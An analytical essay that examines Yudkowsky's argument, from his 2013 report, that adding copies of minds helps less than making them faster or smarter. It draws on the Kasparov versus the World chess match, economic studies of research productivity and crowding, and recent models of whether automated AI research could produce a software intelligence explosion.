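# More minds or smarter minds: "Returns on Population" in Yudkowsky's 2013 report

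## Yudkowsky's ranking of more, faster and smarter minds, and the chess match he used

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI, each improvement helping to produce the next, until machines far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades people argued about it mostly in words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, recast it as a problem in economics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability someone gains by using existing thinking ability to improve minds. Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the return is high enough, and to a smaller one if the return is low, in which case the process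 dies out.

In section 3.4, "Returns on Population", Yudkowsky asks how much problem-solving power a group gains by adding more minds. The answer matters for AI because software is easy to copy. Given enough computers, a program that works as well as one researcher can be run as a thousand researchers, but a thousand may not get much more done than one. In Yudkowsky's most pessimistic scenario, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Each tenfold increase in their number adds the same fixed amount of work, and the copies are not worth their cost.

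The economist Robin Hanson was much more hopeful about copying. He imagined an economy of "ems", software emulations of scanned human brains. The owner of a computer could turn it into a skilled worker almost at once by running an em on it, and Hanson calculated that the world economy would then double in months rather than the current fifteen years or so. No em needs to be cleverer than the person whose brain it came from. Yudkowsky, who had debated Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, thought the model left out nearly everything interesting about machine minds.

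### Four ways to spend computing power on minds

A fixed amount of computing power can go into more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky ranks these uses, informally, as follows:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

The case for speed over quantity starts with a saying among software developers that nine women can't have a baby in one month. A hundred people working for a year do not produce what ten people produce in ten years, because much of the later work depends on earlier results. Similarly, a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but several slow processors cannot always do the work of a fast one.

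Yudkowsky ranks larger brains above more brains because communication between separate brains is limited. Similarly, a processor cut into ten parts that can exchange only a little data will never outperform the original and will often do much worse. He infers that, on many problems, researchers with brains four times as large would outperform four times as many researchers with brains of normal size. He admits in a footnote to "considerable handwaving" here, and the data are thin. Among living humans, brain size correlates with general intelligence at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or something similar could account for part of that.

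Yudkowsky ranks smarter minds above faster or more numerous ones. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better mental algorithms, and holds that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He also uses an example from computer chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine of the 1990s, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 on about a fifth of that computing power.

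This ranking relies heavily on the chimpanzee comparison, which has a rival explanation. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a second debate in 2011, Hanson attributes the human advantage to culture. People could accumulate insights and pass them on through language, while chimpanzees have some culture but too little to cross the threshold at which it becomes useful. On this account, numbers helped humanity a great deal once people could talk to one another. Yudkowsky considers a version of the argument in the 2013 report. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed such thresholds, but is very sceptical that none remain ahead. Under either theory, a crowd of chimpanzees fails at algebra. That failure is good evidence that numbers cannot make up for a missing ability, but rather poor evidence about what a thousand extra minds would add if they already had it.

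In a comment that Yudkowsky printed as a footnote, Hanson also replied to the charge that the em model ignored faster, larger and better minds. He wrote that leaving an effect out of a formal model does not mean thinking it negligible, since every model has to leave out important things. Yudkowsky accepted this but objected that the omissions all biased Hanson's forecasts in the same direction, making them too low. He acknowledged that his own model made only "vague qualitative predictions" and that he did not think he had the data to quantify them as Hanson had, so his ranking gives only the order and not the size of the differences.

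### Parallel and serial work

The ranking rests on a distinction between parallel work, which different minds can do at the same time, and serial work, which has to wait for an earlier step to finish. Searching a hundred archives for a letter is parallel work. Inventing the transistor was serial work, because no one could begin until electricity had been discovered and the news had spread. Extra minds speed up only the parallel part of a project, while faster minds speed up both parts, at least until they have to wait for something outside themselves. Yudkowsky's example is astronomy, where doubling the speed of every astronomer's thought might not speed up progress because they would still have to wait for telescope time.

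Economists summarise the effect of adding people with a crowding exponent, written λ (lambda). They raise the number of parallel researchers, N, to this power to get the pace of progress:

pace ∝ N^λ

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ = 1 and adds nothing if λ = 0. Most of the argument is about values in between, where newcomers partly repeat or obstruct what others are doing, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.6, for example, ten times as many researchers multiply the pace by 10^0.6, or about four, and twice as many multiply it by about one and a half.

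Yudkowsky does not use the exponent λ in his argument about population, but it helps separate two of his claims. In these terms, he asserts that λ is low for groups of humans and doubts that it would be as low for copies of an AI, meaning running instances of one model that all have the same skills. Evidence for the first claim bears on the second only if whatever causes the losses in human groups would also affect copies. He chose his main illustration, a chess game, to show that it might not.

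### Kasparov versus The World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player of the time, played a single game over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars each recommended moves to the team, a fifth expert commented, and the team played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

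Yudkowsky compares the two sides by counting synapses, the connections between brain cells. A human brain has roughly 10^14, so the World Team's five thousand brains had about 5 × 10^17, which he rounds to 10^18. The team still lost to Kasparov, who had 10^14. Yudkowsky grants that the World Team gained a good deal from its numbers, since it played far better than its best individual members, but the gain was small compared with its several-thousandfold advantage in brain tissue.

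He attributes the result of the match to two causes. The first is that people cannot copy skill. Most of the voters were too weak to contribute anything to a given position, and there was no way to give them the ability of their team's strongest player. Each would have had to study for years, and most would never have reached that level. The second is that people cannot copy a thought. A team member who had worked out part of a position could not hand that whole state of mind to a hundred others, have each explore a slightly different continuation, and then merge what they found. The team had to put everything into words, and each reader had to rebuild the idea from them.

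Copies of an AI would escape the first handicap, because each member of a team of 5,000 would start with the full skill of the original. They would also escape at least half of the second, because a computer can duplicate a program's internal state exactly. It is less certain that a hundred diverging states could be merged back into one, and Yudkowsky gives no method for doing so. Copies might also lack the human team's variety, since they would all begin with the same blind spots. A chess player commenting on the match online thought that grandmasters gain so much from analysing together because each sees the position differently.

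The match is a weak measure of how badly humans scale, though. Kasparov was reading the World Team's public forum during the game, so he could see his opponents' plans while his own stayed hidden, and he later said he had used this to his advantage. When Yudkowsky learned of this, he added a footnote conceding that it "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". Nielsen also points out in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov, like the World Team, had advice from other excellent players and from strong chess programs, so he was not playing as a single mind.

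The figure of 10^18 synapses counts all the World Team's voters, but Marko and Haworth, who were both on the team, estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* (1999) that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the official coaches' moves. The rest gathered at the bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts. Counting only those 20, the team had perhaps 2 × 10^15 synapses working on the hard part of the problem, and its advantage over Kasparov falls from several thousand to about twenty. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He wrote that if the count is unfair, it may be unfair in the way that all of civilisation's attempts to pool minds are unfair, because those too include many people who cannot help. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that human groups make poor use of many of their members, but it does not show what happens when a team adds members as good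 as the ones it has, which is the case that matters for AI copies.

The voting system both hurt and helped the team. On one turn 2.4 per cent of the votes went to illegal moves, and moves that experts thought obviously bad sometimes drew as much as 10 per cent. These votes did little harm because they were scattered over many bad moves, while sensible voters clustered on two or three good ones. The team's main strength was the work of Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old coach who kept a public tree of moves, replies and refutations. The tree saved people from re-examining lines that others had already shown to fail, and stronger players began sending Krush their ideas. From move 10 to move 50 the team played her recommendation every time. Nielsen contrasts this with an earlier game in which the former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet voters who had no such organisation.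 The way people on a team combine their work evidently matters much more than how many of them there are.

The way the World Team lost supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis better than his synapse count does. At move 54 the team followed the advice of Krush and the forum and pushed a pawn, which gave Kasparov a forced win. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a queen move, and later analysis found that it would have held the draw. At move 58 the forum's analysts knew that one of the candidate moves lost quickly, but Krush's email reached the organisers late and voters chose that move. Both times someone on the team knew of a better move than the one the team played. A group of AI copies would avoid the late email but would still need a way to choose between conflicting analyses.

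It is also uncertain how far the team rose above its best member. Kasparov's rating came from games against the clock, in which players can't take notes or move pieces to test an idea. Much weaker players do far better against strong ones when they have a day for each move and can use books and computers. A commenter under Nielsen's essay reports struggling in correspondence games against people rated 1,000 points lower. Some of the World Team's surprising strength may therefore have come from the extra time rather than the number of players, which would fit Yudkowsky's ranking.

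Later matches between one player and a crowd do not settle the question. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 players in 2024. In 2025 a team of more than 143,000, with five coaches, held the world number one Magnus Carlsen to a draw in 32 moves. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that only 700 votes separated the team's fifth move from one that would have lost a piece. The opponents and the rules differed between the two matches (Carlsen's game began from a shuffled back row), so the draw cannot be attributed to doubling the crowd. The result of a single game is also too coarse to yield a value of λ.

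### How large a team can grow before it wastes its members

When Yudkowsky announced the report on the forum LessWrong in 2013, in *New report*, a reader suggested a better experiment. Teams of two, three and four players with known ratings would practise together, then play many games against individuals and one another. Each team's rating would show how much each extra player had added. Yudkowsky replied that teams of up to five probably scale "pretty well by human standards", not far from proportionally, and that the severe losses come with groups of a hundred, a thousand or a million. The crowding exponent λ would then be close to 1 for a handful of people and would fall as the group grew. This narrows his claim a good deal, and it means that a single value of λ fitted to groups of one size may be badly wrong for another size.

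Other readers offered reasons for the fall. One observed that in a larger group each member spends more effort getting heard and keeping up with others' proposals, until adding a member can do the group more harm than good. Another pointed out that the 5,001st player on a chess team mostly looks at the same promising moves as the others. Computers do better because a program can divide the tree of possible moves into branches and give each processor its own. The remedy is to divide the labour, which requires no telepathy and is roughly what Krush's tree allowed the World Team to do.

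The most useful comment separated estimating from searching. When a crowd estimates a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, its members' errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the first hundred remove 90 per cent of it and the next 9,900 remove only another 9 per cent. The commenter doubted that such a task could use more than a few hundred people. In a search through a very large space of possible solutions, only one person has to succeed. If each searcher has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the answer, a hundred searchers have about a 10 per cent chance and a thousand have about 63 per cent. Returns stay close to proportional for a long while, provided that the searchers do not all look in the same place and that the others can recognise the answer when someone finds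 it. Mathematical proofs meet the second condition easily, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The World Team could not rely on that condition, because at move 54 the coaches' recommendations included the drawing move but the voters had no sure way to tell that it was the right one.

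## Does adding scientists speed up science?

Yudkowsky thought that science as a whole suffered from the same losses as the World Team. Far more scientists worked between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, yet he saw no more relative change in the later period. The pace of real progress seemed roughly constant to him, regardless of the number of scientists. He concluded that science gains more from additional time than from additional people: "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies".

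He had no measurements to support this. He admitted having only "an overwhelmingly distant grasp" of fields outside a handful of his own, though he thought a complete halt or a truly exponential speed-up would have been hard to miss. He also wrote, twice, that the sociology of science was not his field.

### Yudkowsky's explanations and what they imply for copies

Yudkowsky's most charitable explanation is that problems get harder as a field advances, and that fields add scientists at about the rate needed to compensate. He found this believable for the chip maker Intel, which published a roadmap and could hire enough people to keep to it. He found it harder to believe of science in general, where researchers ask for as much money as they can get and the amount they receive depends on politics. He could not see who would be matching the number of scientists to the difficulty of the problems.

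Another possibility is that science consists mostly of serial work. The most important discoveries build on earlier ones, and once the best-placed people are working on the best available problems, everyone else has "nothing to do". If either explanation is right, Yudkowsky reasoned, human scientists already work in groups about as efficiently as they reasonably can. Adding copies of an AI would then speed up science little more than adding human scientists does.

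His remaining explanations concern human limitations. The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Adding scientists cannot make the older generation retire sooner, but the delay comes from human stubbornness and ageing brains, which AIs need not have.

Yudkowsky also wondered why a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a ten-thousand-person corporation. He guessed that any organisation lets at most five people become its "heroes", and that everyone else senses that the positions are taken and stops trying. He did not find this explanation very plausible, and suggested that a few leaders' limited attention might produce the same result. Copies that did not care about status would have no reason to hold back, but limited attention could still affect them.

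Yudkowsky's most cynical suggestion is that institutions know how to produce papers and PhDs but not how to produce scientists. On this view, the skill of doing science passes down through rare lineages of experts, and funders cannot tell who has it. His example in 2013 was China, which graduated more PhDs than any other country without dominating technology. If this is right, the official number of scientists has grown much faster than the number of people who can do science, so history provides little evidence about the effect of adding more people who can. Copying an AI that had the skill would also copy the skill.

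Yudkowsky thought that adding scientists speeds up science so little more likely because of human failings than because of limits in the problems themselves. His hopes for copies of an AI depend heavily on that judgement, and he offered little evidence for it.

### Research effort has grown much faster than its results

Economists have since measured something close to the pattern he described. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) compared research effort in the United States with growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. It measured effort by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, which gave the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and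 the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a little less than half, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold.

They found the same pattern in narrower areas. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity also fell for most crop yields, for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and in the large majority of companies in their sample.

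This supports Yudkowsky's impression, at least for technology. But research productivity here is growth divided by the number of researchers, so it falls whenever the number of researchers rises and growth does not, whatever the reason. The paper's title names one possible cause, that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention others in their conclusion, including a decline in spending on basic science and companies doing research mainly to defend their market position.

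Some of the difficulty of research may also come from human limits. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. He argued that people must learn more and more before they can advance a field. Copies of a trained AI would start with that learning, so they might avoid some of the difficulty that seems to come from the research problems themselves.

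The measures for science itself are weaker. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. In one survey they cite, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. However, the Nobel committees choose only a few discoveries each year, so such a survey could show that discoveries had become better but would miss most of an increase in their number. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress has very clearly declined relative to the people and money devoted to science, but they find the trend in total progress much less clear.

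Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that harder problems are the main cause, because new instruments make difficult questions easier and new fields such as molecular biology and computer science supply fresh easy ones. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar argument about technology, in which electricity replaces steam and semiconductors follow. If new fields made up for the exhaustion of old ones, research productivity should have held steady across the economy even as it fell within each industry, but economy-wide productivity fell too. This is a good reply to the claim that new fields cancel the effect, but it does not rule out the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, which is failing institutions.

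Other economists question whether research productivity has fallen at all. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examined patents and growth at American firms over four decades. Patents per unit of research input rose, and a given percentage increase in research input brought at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. Only the growth that patents did not account for declined.

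Yudkowsky's suspicion of papers and PhDs also applies to patents, since a company can learn to file more without inventing more. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* partly answers this concern by reporting little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting. If Fort and her co-authors are right, human research has scaled better than Yudkowsky believed, and the economic slowdown has other causes. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, applies the dispute to AI. If Bloom's account is right, a large supply of AI researchers could revive economic growth, but it might do much less if something else is limiting growth.

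### Dead stars, small teams and crowded fields

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and defined the subfields each had worked in using an algorithm that matches papers by topic. They then compared 3,076 of these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent researchers were still alive. After a death, the researcher's collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The extra papers came mostly from people in other fields, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited.

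Prominent scientists seem to keep some good work out of their fields while they live. But total output rose by only about 5 per cent after a death, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. One death is a weak test because other established figures remain. Still, the effect would have to be many times larger to explain why a 23-fold increase in research effort failed to raise growth.

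The details fit Yudkowsky's hero theory better than Planck's remark. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to shut rivals out. Outsiders apparently did not want to challenge a leader, which resembles Yudkowsky's picture of people who see that the hero's position is taken. Most of the new entry came in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, though entry was weaker where the star's collaborators controlled funding or publication. The study covers only the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields with very different team structures, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

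His comparison of startups and corporations also has some support. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It found that small teams more often disrupted their fields with new ideas, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Researchers usually call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. This measure is rough. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it does not count the paper on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as disruptive.

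Team size is separate from the number of scientists, since a thousand people can form ten teams of a hundred or two hundred teams of five. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 preprint by Wu and his co-authors, attributes some of the difference between large and small teams to the choice of topic and research design. Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that funders should support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". Anyone running a thousand copies of an AI could easily follow that advice.

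Crowding across a whole field is harder to avoid. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They estimate that 49 per cent of papers are disruptive when a field publishes 1,000 a year, 27 per cent at 10,000, and 13 per cent at 100,000. They suggest that overloaded readers rely on famous papers, and that new ideas arrive too fast for any one to gather a following.

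By these estimates, a hundredfold increase in papers still raises the number of disruptive ones roughly 27-fold, from about 490 to 13,000, even though their share falls. The number in the top 5 per cent on the same measure rises only about sevenfold, from 88 to 600, because their share drops from 8.8 to 0.6 per cent. These figures suggest that growth adds much more ordinary work than work that redirects a field. They don't give a value for the crowding exponent, because they count papers rather than researchers and people cite differently in large fields.

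Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes. Fields get older as they grow, and an old field may have settled on its central papers for good reasons, although Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond that of time. They also found that veteran scientists cite famous papers more often when more papers are being published in their field, which suggests that the cause is crowding rather than the ageing minds that Planck blamed.

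AI copies could read much more than people can, but a larger population of them would also write more. Unless they had a good way to sort the results, each would still see a shrinking share of what the others had found. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make the problem worse in human science. They liken producing more papers with AI to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. Their warning applies mainly to AI working within today's journals and universities, and less to a group of AIs that can check and build on its own results.

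### Crowding and difficulty look the same in the historical record

Economists can put harder problems and crowded researchers into one equation:

g = a · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, S is the number of researchers, a is a constant and λ is the crowding exponent introduced earlier. The difficulty exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly progress gets harder as a field advances. If β is 1, for example, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

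The equation also explains how the balance can arise without anyone coordinating it, which puzzled Yudkowsky. When technology advances quickly, problems get harder quickly and progress slows. If progress is slow, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and progress speeds up. With a steadily growing workforce, g therefore settles at a constant rate.

Suppose researchers increase by 4 per cent a year and technology improves by a steady 1 per cent. For g to stay constant, the gain from extra researchers must exactly cancel the added difficulty, so λ × 4 = β × 1, and β/λ = 4. The history fits λ = 1 and β = 4, which means no crowding and problems that quickly get harder. It fits λ = 0.5 and β = 2 equally well, and a longer record of the same steady growth would not distinguish between the two.

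The two cases differ sharply if the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold and then goes on growing by 4 per cent a year:

| Effect of a sudden tenfold increase | λ = 1, β = 4 | λ = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress just after the increase | 10 times the old pace | 3.2 times the old pace |
| Progress in the first ten years | 44 years' worth at the old pace | 27 years' worth at the old pace |
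| Eventual lead over the original path | 58 years | 58 years |

The eventual lead is the same because it depends only on the ratio of λ to β, which we can infer from history. But how soon the lead arrives depends on λ itself, and that timing matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion.

This weakens one step in Yudkowsky's argument. He treated both harder problems and serial work as reasons that copies would help less. But if difficulty explains the whole record and λ is 1, human scientists do not reduce one another's output. Ten times as many equally able copies would then speed up progress tenfold at first, and the gain would fade as the problems became harder. Serial work, by contrast, lowers λ for any kind of mind.

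*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 3/4, a value taken from Bloom and his co-authors. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research effort makes research only about 30 times faster. The choice of λ also changes β, the estimate of difficulty. For the American economy, the estimate of β is 3.1 with λ at 1 but 2.4 with λ at 3/4, because crowding then accounts for some of the lost productivity. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that crowding and difficulty are hard to separate. Bloom and his co-authors assumed the value of 3/4 to check their results, and they wrote that economists had no consensus on λ. One economist had considered values above 1 because researchers might help one another.

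More direct estimates point towards substantial crowding. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes two meta-analyses by the economists Neves and Sequeira, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs but only weakly diminishing returns to the accumulated stock of ideas. But such studies commonly measure output by patents or total factor productivity, so they have the same measurement problems as the dispute between Bloom and Fort. Even with a reliable estimate that λ is low for humans, we would not know whether serial work or human institutions had caused it.

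Part of the apparent crowding may come from a decline in researchers' average ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the most able people tend to become researchers first, so a growing profession has to draw on less able ones. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent crowding to this decline. Identical copies would all be equally able, so their λ would be closer to 1. It is easy to count this correction twice, though, because Bloom and colleagues already give less weight to lower-paid researchers.

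Bloom and colleagues expect duplicated work and a shortage of talent to do more harm when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. AI copies would not bring a shortage of talent, but they could arrive suddenly, so estimates from decades of slow growth may underestimate how much work they would duplicate. A thousand copies started at the same time with the same knowledge could easily choose the same experiment.

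## Copies and smarter models in theories of automated AI research

Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research need an estimate of crowding among copies, which studies of human science do not provide. Much of their forecasting concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. With no new chips, the population of AI researchers grows only when better software lets the same chips run more of them.

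### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much research labour. To estimate how much faster its software would improve, they add speed and computing power to the economists' equation. Leaving aside the growing difficulty of the problems, it becomes:

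pace ∝ (speed × N^λ)^α × C^(1−α)

Here N is the number of researchers, C is the computing power available for experiments, and α (alpha) is the share of progress that comes from labour rather than experiments. They set λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, and hold C fixed. Under these assumptions, having 30 times as many copies multiplies the pace of research by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Running the copies 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two changes make research about 15 times faster.

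Yudkowsky ranked speed above quantity without saying by how much. On these figures, the company would need about 290 times as many copies to match the gain from thirtyfold speed. Speed beats copies for any λ below 1, because the crowding penalty applies only to copies, but the size of the gap depends heavily on λ. At 0.9, thirty times as many copies would give a factor of 4.6, close to the 5.5 from thirtyfold speed. Davidson and Houlden write that they know of no good evidence about λ.

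Davidson and Houlden also used estimates from five AI researchers. The researchers' guesses about the overall effect of such a workforce implied software progress about 10 times faster, while their separate estimates for each source of improvement implied progress 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

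### Whether the acceleration continues

Progress could speed up sharply and then slow down again, so a large jump in pace is not enough for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles each time the total research labour spent on it doubles. They count software as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies.

At their median values, doubling the copies multiplies the pace of research by 2^0.3, a gain of 23 per cent. But the improved software is harder to improve further, which cuts the pace by 16 per cent when the difficulty exponent β is 0.25. The net gain is about 3.5 per cent, so each doubling arrives slightly sooner than the last. The ratio of the two exponents, r = λα/β, is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. If r were exactly 1, the two effects would cancel and software would keep doubling at regular intervals. If r were below 1, each doubling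 would take longer than the one before.

Their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. With λα still at 0.3, each doubling takes 37 per cent longer than the last at the bottom of the range and 14 per cent less time at the top. They put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 per cent. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits, so even an explosion eventually ends. Overall, they guess there is a 60 per cent chance that software alone produces more than three years' worth of recent AI progress in one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it produces more than ten years' worth.

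Davidson and Houlden reached their median of 1.2 by adjusting a figure from computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They doubled this figure to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models. They then raised it to account for improvements made after the main training run, and lowered it because the chips are fixed and returns probably worsen over time. If a doubling of training efficiency counted as only one doubling of copies, the same adjustments would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Their forecast of an explosion therefore depends heavily on model quality, although the equation has no separate term for it.

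### Counting smarter models as extra copies

Davidson and Houlden count a smarter model as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. In the LessWrong discussion of their paper, a reader objected that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances in a month that almost no number of human-level researchers working in parallel could make. The reader argued that someone who had absorbed the whole internet would approach problems from a new direction, and might find many easy ideas that everyone else had missed. We could then learn little about such a mind from data on growing numbers of human-level researchers.

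Davidson agreed that quality would probably drive most of the progress. He defended the conversion by breaking it into small steps. One can ask how many average researchers equal someone slightly above average, even if no number of them would equal a genius. Suppose research becomes 1.5 times faster either when ability rises by one standard deviation or when the number of copies triples. If these rates hold for every further standard deviation, making research ten times faster takes about 5.7 standard deviations, since 1.5^5.7 ≈ 10. The same speedup would take 3^5.7, or a little over 500, times as many copies.

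Davidson called the assumption that extra copies keep helping forever "unrealistic in the extreme" if it refers to literal copies. He defended it because most of the copies in his calculation stand for greater ability, so the argument doesn't require that 500 literal copies could do the job. He hoped that the error in this assumption and the error in converting quality into copies would roughly cancel.

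The defence is internally consistent, but it requires each step in ability to be worth as much as the last. The evidence for the size of a step comes from toy experiments in machine learning and from differences between people, and the calculation extends it far beyond the human range. Davidson thought steps above that range might be worth more, for the reason the reader had given, but his check on the size of the steps suggested that he had given quality too much weight. His median values imply that ten times the effective training compute makes researchers about four times as productive, while a calculation based on a survey of AI company staff gave only 2.2 times. He doubted the lower figure as well, because it would make a better-trained model worth less than running more copies.

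Another commenter thought that a single number for "software" lumped too much together, and wanted at least to separate efficiency from quality.

### Research tasks that copies cannot do

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, makes this kind of distinction in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and drops the assumption behind it.

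Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. In his model, capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency therefore sets the effective number of copies. The tasks complement one another, so a lot of well-written code is of limited use if nobody can choose a worthwhile experiment. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how far plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At 0, an abundance of one doesn't help at all, and he uses a value of 0.61.

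This puts a ceiling on what copies can add. If AI can do a share c of the tasks, even an unlimited number of copies can multiply research capacity by at most

(1/(1−c))^(1/(1−σ))

The ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6, when AI can do half the tasks, and 10^2.56, or about 370, when it can do 90 per cent. In the first case, human researchers can move to the other half of the tasks and put twice as much effort into each. The abundance of automated work then makes up for some of the remaining shortage of human work, which raises the gain from 2 to about 6. With σ at 0, the abundance would add nothing, and the two ceilings would be 2 and 10.

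Tadepalli's formula also shows how quickly a growing population of copies reaches the ceiling:

| AI labour compared with the human workforce | Research capacity if AI can do half the tasks | Research capacity if AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 5.5 times | 68 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 times | 210 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | 370 times |

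If a company has AI labour equal to a hundred times its human workforce, and the AI can do half the tasks, running ten times as many copies would raise its research capacity by about 6 per cent. A model that could do 90 per cent of the tasks would raise it more than twelvefold. Tadepalli then applies the crowding exponent λ, so the pace of progress rises by less than research capacity in either case.

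Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a similar limit in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. More robots clear the low branches sooner, but only a taller robot can reach the higher apples.

In Tadepalli's model, greater capability is not enough without greater efficiency. A model that can do more tasks spreads the same computing power over more work, and total research capacity can never exceed the combined labour of the people and the AIs, so ten times the labour gives only 11 times the capacity in the table, even at 90 per cent. An explosion therefore needs two returns above 1, meaning that each doubling of total research effort must more than double both the effective number of copies and the ceiling.

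Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 and the return on capability at 3.45. The efficiency figure compares the falling computing cost of a fixed level of performance with the growth in research staff. For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, and this has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could still do.

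Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, varying the inputs within their plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. Efficiency was the lower return, and so the tighter limit, in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and that input accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

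Tadepalli's result concerns whether the number of copies or their quality is improving too slowly, so it does not show that number matters more. He also counts much of what people call quality as efficiency. Within a single task, he treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts as a larger number of ordinary ones. The reader's objection to Davidson therefore applies here too, but only within each task. Because the model always leaves some work for humans, it cannot describe fully automated research, which is where Davidson and Houlden begin.

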